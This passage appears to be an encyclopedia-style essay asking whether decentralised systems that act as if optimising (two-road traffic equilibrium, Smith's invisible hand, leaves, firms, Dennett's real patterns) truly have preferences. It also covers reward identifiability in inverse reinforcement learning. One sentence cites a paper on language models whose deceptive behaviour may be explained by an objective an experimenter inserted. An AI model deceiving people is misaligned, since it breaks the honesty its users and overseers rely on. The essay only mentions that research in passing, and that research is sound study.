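# Whether a decentralised system that behaves as if it were optimising really has a preference

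## What it means for a system without a controller to act as if it had an aim

A *decentralised system* has many parts that act on local information and local incentives, and no part directs the whole. Markets, road traffic and insect colonies are the usual examples, and biologists would add natural selection. Some of these systems behave as a single planner would if it were trying to make some quantity as large, or as small, as possible. Often none of the parts has any notion of that quantity.

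A system's *objective* is a single number that its behaviour tends to raise or lower. The system shows *as-if optimisation* when it behaves as an optimiser of that number would, whether or not anything is trying to optimise it. Philosophers, economists and biologists disagree about whether the objective is a real feature of the system that helps to cause its behaviour or a convenience for the people who build models.

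People use "as if" to describe quite different cases. The blog post *An illusion of purpose in emergent phenomena?* (2024) lists a flock of starlings that moves as if it had a leader, though each bird only follows a few neighbours, and a bakery that has fresh bread every morning as if somebody were in charge of the bread supply. It isn't obvious which quantity is going up or down in either case. Light is a clearer case because it usually takes the path with the shortest travel time, but a ray of light has no parts with interests of their own. Road traffic has both drivers who want something and a quantity that we can write down.

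### Two roads

Sheffi (1985), in *Urban Transportation Networks*, a textbook for transport engineers, works through about the smallest case there is. Five units of traffic (a unit might be a thousand cars an hour) have to get from one place to another, and two roads connect the places. Write x1 and x2 for the traffic on each road. Both roads slow down as they fill up:

- the first road takes t1 = 2 + x1 minutes;
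- the second road takes t2 = 1 + 2·x2 minutes.

The second road is quicker when empty, but its travel time rises twice as fast with traffic. Each driver takes whichever road is quicker, given what everyone else is doing. If the two times differ, drivers on the slower road gain by switching, so with traffic on both roads, it can settle only where t1 = t2. Putting x2 = 5 − x1 gives 2 + x1 = 1 + 2·(5 − x1), so x1 = 3 and x2 = 2, and both roads take 5 minutes. Transport researchers call this a user equilibrium, meaning that no driver can get a shorter trip by changing routes alone.

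Nothing so far involves a quantity that the traffic as a whole minimises. But there is one. Draw each road's travel time as a curve that rises with traffic, take the area under the curve from zero up to the traffic that the road actually carries, and add the two areas together:

z = ∫₀^x1 (2 + w) dw + ∫₀^x2 (1 + 2w) dw = 2·x1 + x1²/2 + x2 + x2²

Substituting x2 = 5 − x1 gives z = 1.5·x1² − 9·x1 + 30. Its lowest value is 16.5, at x1 = 3, which is where the drivers end up.

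The match follows from how z changes when traffic moves between the roads. If a small amount of traffic moves from the second road to the first, the area under the first curve grows by t1 times that amount, and the area under the second shrinks by t2 times that amount. The slope of z is therefore t1 − t2, which works out as 3·x1 − 9. Whenever the second road is slower, the slope is negative, so drivers who switch to save themselves time also lower z without meaning to. Where z is lowest, the two times are equal and nobody has a reason to switch.

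This requires the drivers to switch a few at a time. For example, when x1 = 1, the first road takes 3 minutes and the second takes 9. If everyone on the second road switched at once, x1 would rise to 5 and z would still be 22.5.

The total time everyone spends driving, which is different from z, is x1·t1 + x2·t2, or 3·x1² − 19·x1 + 55. This total is 25 at the equilibrium, but the lowest possible total is about 24.92, at x1 = 19/6.

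| Traffic on first road (x1) | t1 | t2 | z | Total travel time | Longest journey anyone makes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 9 | 22.5 | 39 | 9 |
| 2 | 4 | 7 | 18 | 29 | 7 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 16.5 | 25 | 5 |
| 19/6 (about 3.17) | 5.17 | 4.67 | 16.54 | 24.92 | 5.17 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 18 | 27 | 6 |
| 5 | 7 | 1 | 22.5 | 35 | 7 |

The gap is tiny in this example, but its cause is general. A driver who joins a road slows down everyone already on it, and drivers don't take that delay into account. At the equilibrium, extra traffic adds to total travel time at a rate of 8 minutes per unit on the first road (5 for the newcomers and 3 for the people they delay) and 9 on the second (5 plus 4). Shifting a little traffic to the first road would therefore reduce the total. But the drivers who shifted would have a slower drive, so they would drift back unless something like a toll on the second road deterred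 them.

The quantity z is the sum of the travel times we would record if cars joined empty roads one after another and we noted each car's time as it joined. No driver experiences this sum, because every car on a road ends up with the same final travel time. Sheffi finds no intuitive economic or behavioural meaning in it.

### Where the formula came from

Boyce, Mahmassani and Nagurney (2004), in *A Retrospective on Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten's Studies*, trace the two-road problem to Kohl in 1841 and the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920. In 1952 the traffic researcher John Wardrop stated two criteria for how traffic might spread over a network. Under the first, all routes in use take equally long and no unused route would be quicker. Under the second, the average journey time is as short as possible, which is what a central controller would aim for. These criteria correspond to the rows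 x1 = 3 and x1 = 19/6 in the table.

Martin Beckmann, Bartlett McGuire and Christopher Winsten supplied what Wardrop had not, a function that the uncontrolled traffic minimises. Their *Studies in the Economics of Transportation* came out as a RAND Corporation report in 1955 and as a book in 1956. They showed that for a road network of any size one can construct an optimisation problem whose solution is the equilibrium, provided that the travel time on each road depends only on the traffic on that road. They used the Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which were then new and which the best point must satisfy when there are constraints such as "no road carries negative traffic". In *Beckmann's transportation network equilibrium model*, Boyce (2013) believes that no economist had used the conditions to formulate a new problem before. The original version was more general than Sheffi's example because it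 also let people give up on a trip when the roads were bad.

As Boyce and his co-authors recount, the 1956 book by Beckmann and others points out that equilibria in mechanics also solve problems of finding a maximum or minimum, and that this had occasionally led to speculation about "nature's grand design". The mathematician Frank Kelly similarly writes in *The Mathematics of Traffic in Networks* that road traffic behaves "as if a central intelligence were directing flows" towards the minimum of a function that he calls rather strange.

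### Fit, cause and preference

There are three different claims that someone might make about the traffic and z:

- Fit: the traffic settles at the split where z is lowest.
- Cause: z helps to bring that split about.
- Preference: the traffic as a whole prefers that split, in something like the way that a driver prefers a shorter drive.

The claim about fit is true, and given the assumptions it is a theorem. But it is too easy to infer the other two claims from it.

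The derivation never used z to explain what caused any driver's choice. Drivers compare t1 with t2, and z falls as a by-product. Someone could reply that, for the traffic as a whole, "z causes it" never meant more than a by-product this reliable. That may be right, but the reply needs an account of causation, which the arithmetic doesn't contain.

More than one objective can also fit the same behaviour. The last column of the table gives the longest journey that anyone makes, and this too is lowest at x1 = 3. It differs from z: the splits x1 = 2 and x1 = 4 have the same z, 18, but the longest journey is 7 minutes at one and 6 at the other. An observer who saw only the settled traffic could credit it with minimising either. More observations would help. In some larger networks the equilibrium still minimises z while everybody's journey is longer than it needs to be (in Braess's paradox, because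 of a new road), which rules out the longest journey as a general objective for traffic. But this evidence only narrows down which objective fits.

Sometimes researchers assume from the start that a decentralised system behaves like an optimiser. *The Principle of Maximum Heterogeneity Optimises Productivity in Distributed Production Systems* (2026), a modelling paper that covers biology, economics and computing, models a single global optimiser instead of parts that compete with one another. It does so partly for mathematical convenience and partly on the assumption that local cooperation and competition add up to something that looks like global optimisation. This is a reasonable way to build a model, and using it doesn't require believing that the optimiser exists.

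The philosopher Donald Davidson drew a related distinction about people's reasons for acting. A reason merely rationalises an action if the action would make sense in light of it, but the reason for which the person acted must also explain the action causally. A man who visits his rich aunt may have both affection and an inheritance in mind, and either would make sense of the visit, but that doesn't show which one he acted on. Saying that z fits the traffic only rationalises the traffic in this sense.

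The fact that nobody on the road has heard of z doesn't by itself show that the traffic can't prefer a low z, because economists attribute preferences to drivers without requiring the drivers to be aware of them. In *The Determination of Traffic in a Road Network*, Beckmann and McGuire (1955) treat a driver's choice of route as a choice among bundles of money cost, time, risk and irritation. They require only that the choices be consistent, so that no chain of bundles, each preferred to the one before, leads back to the first. From consistent choices one can work out the money value the driver implicitly puts on an hour or a risk, and Beckmann and McGuire say outright that it doesn't matter if the driver is unaware of it. In modern terms the driver has a *utility function*, a rule that gives each outcome a number so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers.

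If unawareness is no objection in the driver's case, it is hard to see why it should be decisive in the traffic's. With −z as its utility function, the traffic would rank the five-minute split highest. But a driver faces alternatives and picks one, while the traffic is never offered two splits to choose between; there are only drivers, each picking a road. So we can write down a utility function, but that leaves open whether it is the utility of anyone or anything.

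Physical systems provide a clearer example of the same point. Kelly mentions Kelvin's result that the voltages in a network of resistors settle into the pattern that produces the least heat for a given flow of current. The voltages match this pattern exactly, but few people would conclude that the resistors prefer to produce less heat.

A system need not have a preference even when the quantity it appears to optimise helps cause its behaviour. Suppose that a city bought a computer that calculated z and told every car where to go. Then z would help cause the split, but the aim would be the engineers', imposed on the traffic from outside. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) discusses the same problem in language models. When an experimenter has inserted an objective, that objective may causally explain the model's deceptive behaviour even if the model has no objective of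 its own. The paper, which cites Davidson, reserves "agency" for behaviour driven by the system's own objective.

A *governing preference* is an objective that belongs to the system as a whole and helps cause what the system does.

### What Smith's invisible hand claimed

Adam Smith's invisible hand is the most famous as-if story in economics, though it is more modest than its reputation. In *Of Restraints Upon the Importation from Foreign Countries*, a chapter of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Smith discusses merchants who keep their capital at home because it feels safer there, and who invest it where the produce will be worth most. Such a merchant raises the country's annual revenue while seeking his own gain. Smith writes that an invisible hand leads him "to promote an end which was no part of his intention".

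The publisher Liberty Fund reprints that sentence under the title *Adam Smith on the natural ordering Tendency of Free Markets*, and most people now read it that way. In *Adam Smith and the Invisible Hand*, Kennedy (2009) argues that the general rule that people benefit the public by pursuing their own interests was invented in the 1930s and later, and that the metaphor explains nothing about how markets work. Whether or not Kennedy is right, Smith's original passage describes individuals with intentions and an effect they didn't intend, which he says is "frequently" good for society. He doesn't say that a market maximises any quantity or that it has a preference.

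The word "end" can still mislead, because an end normally belongs to somebody. On the two roads, drivers who mean only to save their own time produce the lowest possible z, but their total travel time, which a city council would probably care about, is slightly above the minimum. Anyone giving an invisible-hand explanation therefore has to say which quantity self-interest is supposed to optimise and show that it does.

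### Four positions

The participants in this debate agree on the arithmetic but disagree about what else must be true for an objective like z to count as real, or as a preference. Some of their answers are compatible. For example, a person could accept that z has causal influence and still deny that the traffic prefers anything.

- On the most deflationary view z is only a modelling device, useful for finding the equilibrium, and a description of the roads and the drivers' choices already contains everything that explains the traffic.
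- Others hold that an objective is a real pattern in behaviour if it allows short and reliable predictions of the whole, and captures a regularity that someone who tracked each driver separately would miss.
- A causal test is stricter: z is real if an intervention on it, meaning a change that someone makes from outside, shifts the traffic in the way that minimising the new z would require.
- Finally, there are those who think that a preference requires a unified agent, something that forms attitudes of its own and acts on them, as a committee with a voting procedure perhaps does and a stream of cars does not.

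## The view that the objective is only a modelling device

The economist Milton Friedman gave the best-known defence of as-if reasoning in a 1953 essay on economic method. Critics had complained that economic theory rests on false assumptions about how people and firms make decisions. Friedman answered that a theory should be judged by whether its predictions come true for the phenomena it is about, not by whether its assumptions are realistic.

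A compact ball dropped from a roof falls almost exactly as it would in a vacuum, so the vacuum formula s = ½gt² gives nearly the right time. The formula fails badly for a feather. It also fails for a ball dropped from an aeroplane at 30,000 feet, even though the thinner air there is closer to a vacuum. We have to try the formula to find out where it works, because measuring how close the air pressure is to zero isn't enough.

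Friedman's next example looks more like a decentralised system. The hypothesis is that leaves grow as if each one were deliberately trying to get as much sunlight as possible, given where its neighbours are, and as if it knew the relevant physics and could move wherever it liked. This implies that the south side of a tree should have denser leaves than the north side, but that the difference should shrink or vanish on the northern slope of a hill, which is roughly what we see. Leaves don't know any physics, but Friedman doesn't count this against the hypothesis, because it is only about how dense they are. He also gives the usual explanation, that sunlight helps leaves grow, so more of them survive where there is more sun. He prefers this explanation because it belongs to a more general theory that covers many other phenomena and has survived more tests, not because it is more realistic.

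Friedman and the statistician Leonard Savage had used a similar example about people. An expert billiards player shoots as if he knew the formulas for the best paths of the balls and could solve them instantly. We can predict his shots this way without believing that he does any mathematics, because someone who couldn't get about the same results wouldn't be an expert. Friedman says that firms likewise behave as if they had calculated how to make the highest expected profit. Their managers may rely on habit or luck, but firms whose habits happen to be profitable grow, while the others lose money and survive only with outside funding.

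The as-if objective also makes the description shorter. Without it, Friedman would need one rule for trees in open fields, another for trees on northern slopes, and so on. Saying that leaves behave as if they seek sunlight summarises these rules and lets us extend them to new cases.

Philosophers still argue about whether Friedman thought theories are only instruments for prediction, but his essay warns that an assumption that works for one purpose may not work for another. His example is basing-point pricing, where competing sellers all quote delivered prices as if the goods came from the same agreed town. A theory on which firms seek monopoly power by any means may predict which industries will adopt this system. It doesn't follow that the theory will also predict whether a prosecutor can find the letters and memoranda that would prove a conspiracy. Success at the first prediction is some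 evidence of success at the second, but how much depends on how closely the two are related. By the same reasoning, z could predict traffic perfectly and still give us little evidence about whether the traffic prefers anything.

The case for calling the objective a device is stronger for z, the quantity from the two-road example, than for the objective of a leaf, a player or a firm, because each of those is a single thing and z belongs to no driver. Sheffi writes that we should view z "strictly as a mathematical construct" for solving equilibrium problems. It is used because, on the network of a whole city, minimising z is easier than solving the equilibrium conditions directly. Drivers were already choosing the quicker road before this usefulness became clear, which according to Sheffi happened only in the late 1960s and early 1970s, when researchers developed methods for finding the minimum.

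### Why a fit alone shows nothing

Friedman defended objectives that make good predictions. The triviality argument starts from the fact that we can find an objective for anything at all, whether or not it predicts anything:

1. Take any behaviour, for example that of a stone lying in a field.
2. Give every possible outcome the same utility, say zero. Nothing that the stone could do would score higher, so lying still is optimal, and so is everything else. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, a magazine article on machine learning, makes this point about a reward that is zero everywhere.
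3. Someone may object that a constant function doesn't favour lying still over rolling away. So use a different function, which is 1 if the stone does exactly what it in fact does in each situation and 0 if it does anything else. Now lying still is the only optimal behaviour.
4. This recipe didn't use any facts about stones. It works equally well for a chess player or, in an example from the research group AI Impacts, a creature that just twitches on the ground.
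5. We therefore knew before looking that some utility function would fit, and a result that we were certain to get can't be evidence of a preference.

An objective is *trivial* if it fits the behaviour only because it would fit any behaviour, or because we built it by a method that would produce a fitting objective for any behaviour. In the example of the two roads, we could say that the traffic minimises a quantity that is always zero, or one that is 0 when x1 = 3 and 1 otherwise. The argument shows that "the traffic minimises something" is an empty claim until someone says which quantities count. It doesn't show that z is trivial, because z comes from the travel times on the roads, and some patterns of traffic would contradict it.

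Economists often deal with this by restricting the utility function, for example by requiring that a shopper prefer more of every good to less. Suppose that bread costs 1 and milk costs 2, and a shopper buys one loaf and two pints for 5. The next week the prices are swapped, and the shopper buys two loaves and one pint, again for 5. In each week the other week's basket would have cost only 4, leaving 1 to spend on more bread and milk. Each basket would therefore need a higher utility than the other, which is impossible. The economist Sydney Afriat proved that a continuous utility function that rises with every good can fit a set of purchases exactly when they contain no cycle of this kind.

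With this restriction, a fit is informative because it could have failed. But to set the restriction, the economist had to decide beforehand what a shopper could sensibly want, and nobody has an equally obvious list for road traffic. We can also exclude trivial objectives by requiring that an objective describe the behaviour more briefly than a list of that behaviour would, or by applying a formal test for agents with non-trivial objectives.

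### Many rewards for the same behaviour

Researchers in machine learning have met the same problem in practice. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, a program observes behaviour and looks for a reward function (a score for what happens in each situation) that the behaviour would maximise. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) developed methods for this, partly to help machines learn skills from experts and partly to find out what reward a "natural system" is optimising. Ng and Russell found that a large set of reward functions makes the same observed behaviour optimal, so they chose the one that most sharply separates that behaviour from the alternatives. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but it came from the researchers, and the behaviour is no evidence that it picks out the right reward.

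Cao, Cohen and Szpruch agree that even perfect information about optimal behaviour doesn't identify the reward. But they also study agents that choose better actions more often without always choosing the best one. If we observe such an agent pursuing the same reward in sufficiently different environments, we can recover that reward, apart from a constant. This limits how far the deflationary view can rely on rewards being unidentifiable. The result assumes, however, that there is a reward to recover and that we know how the agent's choices depend on it.

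Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption that we know how choices depend on the reward. They describe an agent by a pair (p, R), where R is the reward function and p is a "planner", a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. A policy specifies what the agent does in each situation, and a pair fits if p(R) is the agent's actual policy. They suppose the observer knows this policy perfectly, so watching the agent for longer can't help. Even then, every reward function fits with some planner, because one possible planner produces the actual policy whatever the reward is.

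Three odd pairs always fit:

- a reward of zero everywhere, with a planner that ignores rewards;
- a reward of 1 for whatever the agent actually does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that picks the highest immediate reward;
- the negative of that reward, with a planner that picks the lowest immediate reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest pair, though the natural response, doesn't work here. Friedman himself wrote that if one hypothesis fits the evidence then infinitely many do, so we have to choose by a principle such as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Given any pair that fits, we can compute the policy with hardly any extra code, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy. But we can also build each of the odd pairs from the policy with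 a little extra code, so they are about as simple as a fitting pair can be.

Reversing both the planner p and the reward R also takes very little code, so (−p, −R) is about as simple as (p, R). We therefore can't use simplicity to determine whether people want something or want the opposite and are perfectly bad at getting it.

These results hold for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair most people would find reasonable is more complex than the odd ones. Their reason is that a full description of human biases would need a lot of detail, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

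The reversal also works for the road example. We could say that the traffic tries to minimise z and succeeds, or that it tries to maximise z and fails as badly as possible. Both descriptions predict x1 = 3, and their predictions would still match if the city changed the roads.

However, Armstrong and Mindermann were writing about human beings, and they don't conclude that human beings have no preferences. They conclude that people who agree about what somebody wants must share "normative assumptions" about what roughly rational behaviour looks like, which they couldn't have learned from observation alone. If unidentifiability were enough to make an objective unreal, drivers would have no preferences either. The results support only the narrower claim that behaviour alone isn't enough to determine what a system prefers or whether it prefers anything. Anyone who thinks that drivers have preferences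 and traffic doesn't must point to some other difference between them.

### Goals in biology

Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, considers three ways to interpret biologists' statements about goals. They might state objective facts, they might reflect an anthropomorphic bias and so have no place in science, or they might be useful heuristics that are not literally true. He gives different answers for the three areas of biology he examines.

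The oldest debate is about processes that reliably reach some endpoint despite disturbances, such as a tadpole's development into a frog. The biologist Ernst Mayr and the philosopher Ernest Nagel disagreed about what makes such processes goal-directed. But both took it for granted that goal-directedness is a *natural kind*, a category that exists in nature and not just in the way that people sort things. Okasha gives three reasons to doubt this:

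- Biologists use the word "function" constantly but seldom use "goal-directed", although the term is common in neuroscience and psychology.
- The processes have little in common. Knowing how a salamander regrows a limb tells us nothing about how a salmon finds the stream where it hatched.
- Many psychological studies suggest that people see purposes from a young age even where there are none. Perhaps these processes seem to belong together only because they all make the same impression on us.

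Okasha also thinks that attempts to define goals by behaviour have failed. Nagel required that a system be able to reach its endpoint from different starting points and by different paths, and that it correct for disturbances. But a marble in a bowl rolls to the bottom wherever we put it, so Nagel had to add a rather obscure condition to exclude such cases. The traffic on the two roads resembles the marble. If roadworks push x1 away from 3, it will return to 3 after they end.

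Okasha's conclusion in this first debate is sceptical. He argues that goal-directedness could be objective only if the processes share some feature of their internal mechanisms. The best candidate is an inner representation of the goal that helps cause the process. If they share no such feature, we should accept that they don't form a natural kind. z is a poor candidate for such a goal because, although drivers may have travel times in mind, it is hard to find anything on the roads that represents the areas under the two curves.

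Researchers who study animal minds disagree about whether animals act on mental representations of what they want. Experiments can partly test this. In an example from the psychologist Anthony Dickinson, if a rat keeps pressing a lever for food after conditioning has made the food unattractive, it is acting from habit. Okasha tentatively concludes that some animals really act on goals in this sense, because they share our evolutionary history and have similar nervous systems.

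In other cases he thinks the charge of anthropomorphism is fair. Portia spiders detour around obstacles to reach their prey, even when they lose sight of it, and they appear to study the ground before they set off. Experiments have shown that a spider picks its direction at each moment by a simple rule about horizontal lines in its field of view. Explaining the detour as the result of a plan would make it harder to understand.

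Finally, evolutionary biologists often write as if organisms were trying to survive and reproduce as successfully as possible. They may say that a worker honeybee eats other workers' eggs because she wants the queen's offspring to be reared instead, without believing that the bee wants anything. Okasha defends this practice as a heuristic because a goal belongs to the whole organism, whereas a function belongs to a single trait. Talk of goals therefore presupposes that the organism's traits mostly serve the same end, which should worry a strict deflationist. Okasha calls this condition "unity of purpose", and it is also a theme of his 2018 book on agents in evolution.

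Unity of purpose can fail, as when a parasite called the liver fluke makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass every evening and clamp itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. This behaviour serves the parasite and harms the ant, so a biologist who treated the ant as one agent would misunderstand it. But most organisms come close to unity of purpose most of the time, so Okasha concludes that the as-if description captures "a real pattern in nature", which talk of functions alone would miss.

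### Why the device keeps working

Okasha's last conclusion suggests the main reply to the deflationary view, which is that if a device keeps making correct predictions in new conditions, there should be a reason for its success. The quantity z makes such predictions. For example, if the city improves the second road so that t2 = 1 + x2, z becomes x1² − 4·x1 + 17.5, which is lowest at x1 = 2. The traffic does settle there, with both roads taking 4 minutes. The made-up quantity that is 0 at x1 = 3 and 1 everywhere else would still predict x1 = 3.

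A deflationist can answer that the drivers' own incentives already explain why z works. Sheffi shows this for networks of any size by writing down the conditions that hold wherever z is lowest. For any two places with traffic between them, every route in use takes the same time, and no other route takes less. These conditions are equivalent to Wardrop's first criterion, under which no driver can gain by switching routes. z predicts where the traffic settles because Beckmann and his colleagues constructed it to have its minimum there.

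Friedman's examples of leaves and firms can both be explained without assuming that a tree or an industry is trying to maximise anything. Leaves grow where there is sun, and unprofitable firms shrink.

We can also use the incentives to work out when to change the formula. Suppose the city leaves the roads as they originally were but puts a toll on the first one, which drivers dislike as much as 3 extra minutes of travel. They now compare t1 + 3 with t2, so traffic settles at x1 = 2, where the first road takes 4 minutes and the second 7, but the old z still has its minimum at x1 = 3. We can fix z by adding 3·x1, but we know to do this only because we know how much drivers dislike the toll. Drivers can also choose the quicker road when its travel time depends on traffic elsewhere, but Sheffi's formula doesn't cover that case.

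This answer is convincing for the two roads, where we know what the drivers want and can work out how their choices add up. It is less helpful when we don't know the parts' incentives or can't calculate their combined effect, because the objective may then be our only way to predict what the whole will do. Even on the roads, explaining why z works doesn't show that z is unreal. The motion of molecules explains the temperature of a gas, but few people conclude from this that gases have no temperature.

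## The view that the objective is a real pattern in behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett asked whether people really have beliefs and desires, which is the same kind of question as whether traffic really has an objective. We predict what other people will do by assuming that they have beliefs and desires, and our predictions are usually right. Some philosophers conclude that beliefs are things in the head, as blood cells are things in the body, and others conclude that beliefs are a useful fiction. Dennett thought that beliefs and desires are real in the way that a pattern is real. His argument doesn't require the pattern to be in a person's behaviour, so we can also apply it to objectives like z.

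### The intentional stance

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes several ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, we find out its physical make-up and apply the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as its designer intended, so we can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the *intentional stance*, we treat it as a rational agent:

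1. Work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and what it has had a chance to learn.
2. Work out what it ought to want, given its needs and purposes.
3. Predict that it will do whatever would best satisfy those wants if those beliefs were true.

Predicting behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires works on people almost all the time, and on most other mammals most of the time. An electrician even used this strategy to explain to Dennett how to protect a water pump from lightning. He said that lightning wants to find the best way to the ground, but sometimes gets tricked into taking a second-best path.

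Dennett holds that a system has beliefs and desires if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably in many different situations, and that there is nothing more to having them. Most people would say that lightning only behaves as if it wanted something. Dennett does not separate things that really have beliefs from things we merely treat that way, because he thinks the sorting would either never end or be arbitrary.

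He does allow for enormous differences of degree. We could credit a thermostat with about half a dozen beliefs, but they concern heat only because someone connected the device to a boiler. Connected to something else, it could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. As we add sensors and things it can do, fewer interpretations fit, and for a person practically only one does. Traffic on the two roads would be near the thermostat's end of this scale, with one desire (a low z) and hardly any beliefs.

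Dennett also considers Martians who know enough physics to predict every particle on Wall Street and have no use for the intentional stance. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, they foresee every movement of his fingers and every vibration of his vocal cords. Dennett argues that they would still miss something objective. Countless other movements, by other people, would have had the same effect on the market, and what they have in common is that each is an order for 500 shares. Similarly, x1 = 3 covers a huge number of ways to assign individual cars to the two roads, and someone who tracked every car could miss what they have in common.

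### When a pattern is real

Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) gives a more exact test, using six pictures called frames. Each frame has ten rows of ninety dots. A program printed each row in alternating runs of ten black and ten white dots, starting with black, to make five black bars, but random noise changed some of the dots. The bars are obvious in frame D, where the noise is 1%, and nobody can see them in frame F, where it is 50%.

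Suppose we want to send someone an exact copy of a frame. We can always list the dots one by one, which takes 900 bits. If the frame has a pattern, we can use fewer bits by describing the bars and then listing the exceptions. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has found that description.

The last clause matters because it takes about 10 bits to name one dot out of 900, so simply listing the exceptions soon takes too many bits. According to information theory, a more efficient code can approach a length of 900 × [−p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)] bits when noise changes a share p of the dots. Both methods also need a few bits to describe the bars.

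| Frame | Dots changed by noise | Bits to name each exception | Bits with an efficient code |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1% | 90 | 73 |
| B | 10% | 900 | 422 |
| A and C | 25% | 2,250 | 730 |
| E | 33% | 2,970 | 823 |
| F | 50% | 4,500 | 900 |

In frame A the simple list is longer than the picture, but the bars are still real because a better code would save about 170 bits. In frame F no code based on the bars saves anything.

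Often we don't need an exact copy. We can say "bars with 25% noise", which takes very few bits, and accept that we will be wrong about a quarter of the dots. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the errors matter and how much work a better description would take. Dennett's examples from science include using Newton's mechanics instead of Einstein's, and treating people in a market as perfectly rational and informed. An objective can therefore be a real pattern even if the system often fails to optimise it.

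A pattern also needn't match any structure inside the system that produces it. Dennett made similar bars by another method, starting with black dots scattered most thickly around five evenly spaced positions in each row. He then repeatedly picked three vertically adjacent dots at random and gave all three the colour of the majority. Sharp edges appeared, although none of the steps was defined in terms of edges. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if we could find their pattern in the structure of the brain. Dennett replies that many small events can produce an orderly result "as if by a hidden hand".

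Dennett's most striking example, John Conway's Game of Life, is fully decentralised. Each cell of a grid is on or off, and its next state depends only on its current state and its eight neighbours. If exactly two neighbours are on, the cell stays as it is; if exactly three are on, it is on at the next step; otherwise it is off. With enough cells, one can build a computer out of moving shapes on this grid, and the computer could play chess. We could predict the grid by applying the rule to trillions of cells for hundreds of thousands of steps, or by asking what a player who wants checkmate would do next. The second method is vastly quicker but riskier, because the program may play badly. No cell wants checkmate, but Dennett thinks that an observer who never noticed the chess would have missed a real pattern.

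### Beating the rivals

The same test answers the triviality argument that some objective fits anything. *True Believers* gives the example of the lectern at which Dennett was speaking. We could explain why it stays put by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there. But we already knew that the lectern wouldn't move, and we chose its beliefs and desires to match, so the intentional stance gave us no new prediction.

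A footnote in *Real Patterns* discusses a similar trick, which is to call a picture "frame F" instead of listing its 900 dots. The name seems much shorter than the list, but a system that could name every possible picture would need 2⁹⁰⁰ names, and the longest would take as many bits as the list. The objective made to fit the stone in the field likewise saves nothing, because to state it in full we have to describe what the stone does.

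Dennett compares two abstract points, the centre of gravity of a planet and the centre of the smallest sphere containing every sock he has ever lost. We can define both precisely, but only the centre of gravity helps us describe real forces. z resembles the centre of gravity in this respect, because it gives the right split when the city rebuilds a road.

"The traffic settles where z is lowest" is far shorter than a record of every car, but so is "the traffic settles where both roads take equally long", which makes the same predictions without mentioning anything that the traffic minimises. The settled traffic is therefore a real pattern by Dennett's criterion, but this doesn't show that we need a goal to describe it. The case for z is stronger on a city's network, where z makes the equilibrium easier to find. The case for a goal is stronger still for chess on the grid, since nobody has a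 comparably short description that leaves out what the player is trying to do.

### Organisations and economic agents

In *Organizations as true believers* (2002), the philosopher Deborah Tollefsen applies Dennett's approach to collectives and argues that corporations really do have beliefs and intentions. Her dissertation, *Interpreting Organizations* (2002), starts from the fact that people attribute attitudes to groups in law, social science and everyday conversation. Most philosophers explained these attributions through the members' attitudes and didn't accept the group itself as a genuine agent. Tollefsen replies that if having attitudes means being open to successful interpretation, some groups have them. For example, we may be able to predict that an airline will match a competitor's fares without knowing which employee will decide to do it.

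The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* is more cautious. It treats explanatory success as only initial evidence that talk of a group's attitudes is more than a metaphor, because false theories sometimes explain things well. Accepting that evidence also doesn't commit us to a group mind. *Can Fictional Superhuman Agents have Mental States?* (2017) raises the worry that an argument from the way people talk may prove too much, because people also talk about what superhuman agents want. Dennett could reply that he requires predictive success, not just popularity. He remarks that people have made money by selling astrological patterns but never by betting on them.

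The philosopher and economist Don Ross defends a similar view of economic agents. In *Real Patterns and the Ontological Foundations of Microeconomics*, Ross (1995) proposes that philosophers revise their idea of what economics is about. The review article *Are we witnessing a revolution in methodology of economics?* (2008) traces his later challenge to the usual picture largely to Dennett. In *The Economic Agent*, Ross argues that an agent in economics is whatever has a utility function. It might be a person, but economists more often model firms, households and countries as agents. He thinks they are entitled to do this whenever it yields predictions and explanations that connect with other established models.

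An agent in this sense need not calculate anything. A starfish has no brain, but it pursues prey and flees from predators. Habits spread over many branch offices may lead a large firm to respond to changing prices in the way that maximises its profits, even though no employee or computer has worked out the strategy. Ross's view therefore conflicts with Okasha's suggestion that real goal-directedness would need an inner representation of the goal.

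Ross's standard can also count against a supposed agent. If a household prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, economists stop treating it as one agent and model the husband and wife separately. They do the same with a firm whose managers and shareholders want different things.

His example from international trade is harder to assess. Since 1962 economists have predicted trade between two countries with a "gravity" equation based on their incomes, their populations and the distance between them. For years its only support was that it fitted the data. Economists accepted it as a proper part of trade theory once they could derive it from a model in which countries choose production and trade rationally. But the equation was already making the predictions without that model. The countries' objectives added a link to the rest of economics, which is valuable but isn't the kind of saving that the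 bar pictures illustrate.

Ross mostly defends the agency of the units that compete in a market. A firm can be an agent in his sense without the market being one, so anyone who thinks the market as a whole has a preference needs a separate justification for describing it that way.

Biologists disagree in the same way about natural selection. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith calls thinking of evolution in terms of agents with agendas a trap because, although it often helps, it tends to mislead us about foundational questions. *Agential thinking* (Veit, 2021) recounts Dennett's reply that he had expected a parade of embarrassing mistakes in Godfrey-Smith's book and found none. Veit thinks Dennett overstates his case but agrees that the critics should give examples, and he sets out to supply some. The dispute matters for Dennett's view because an intentional description that regularly misleads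 biologists would fail his own test.

### Measuring it

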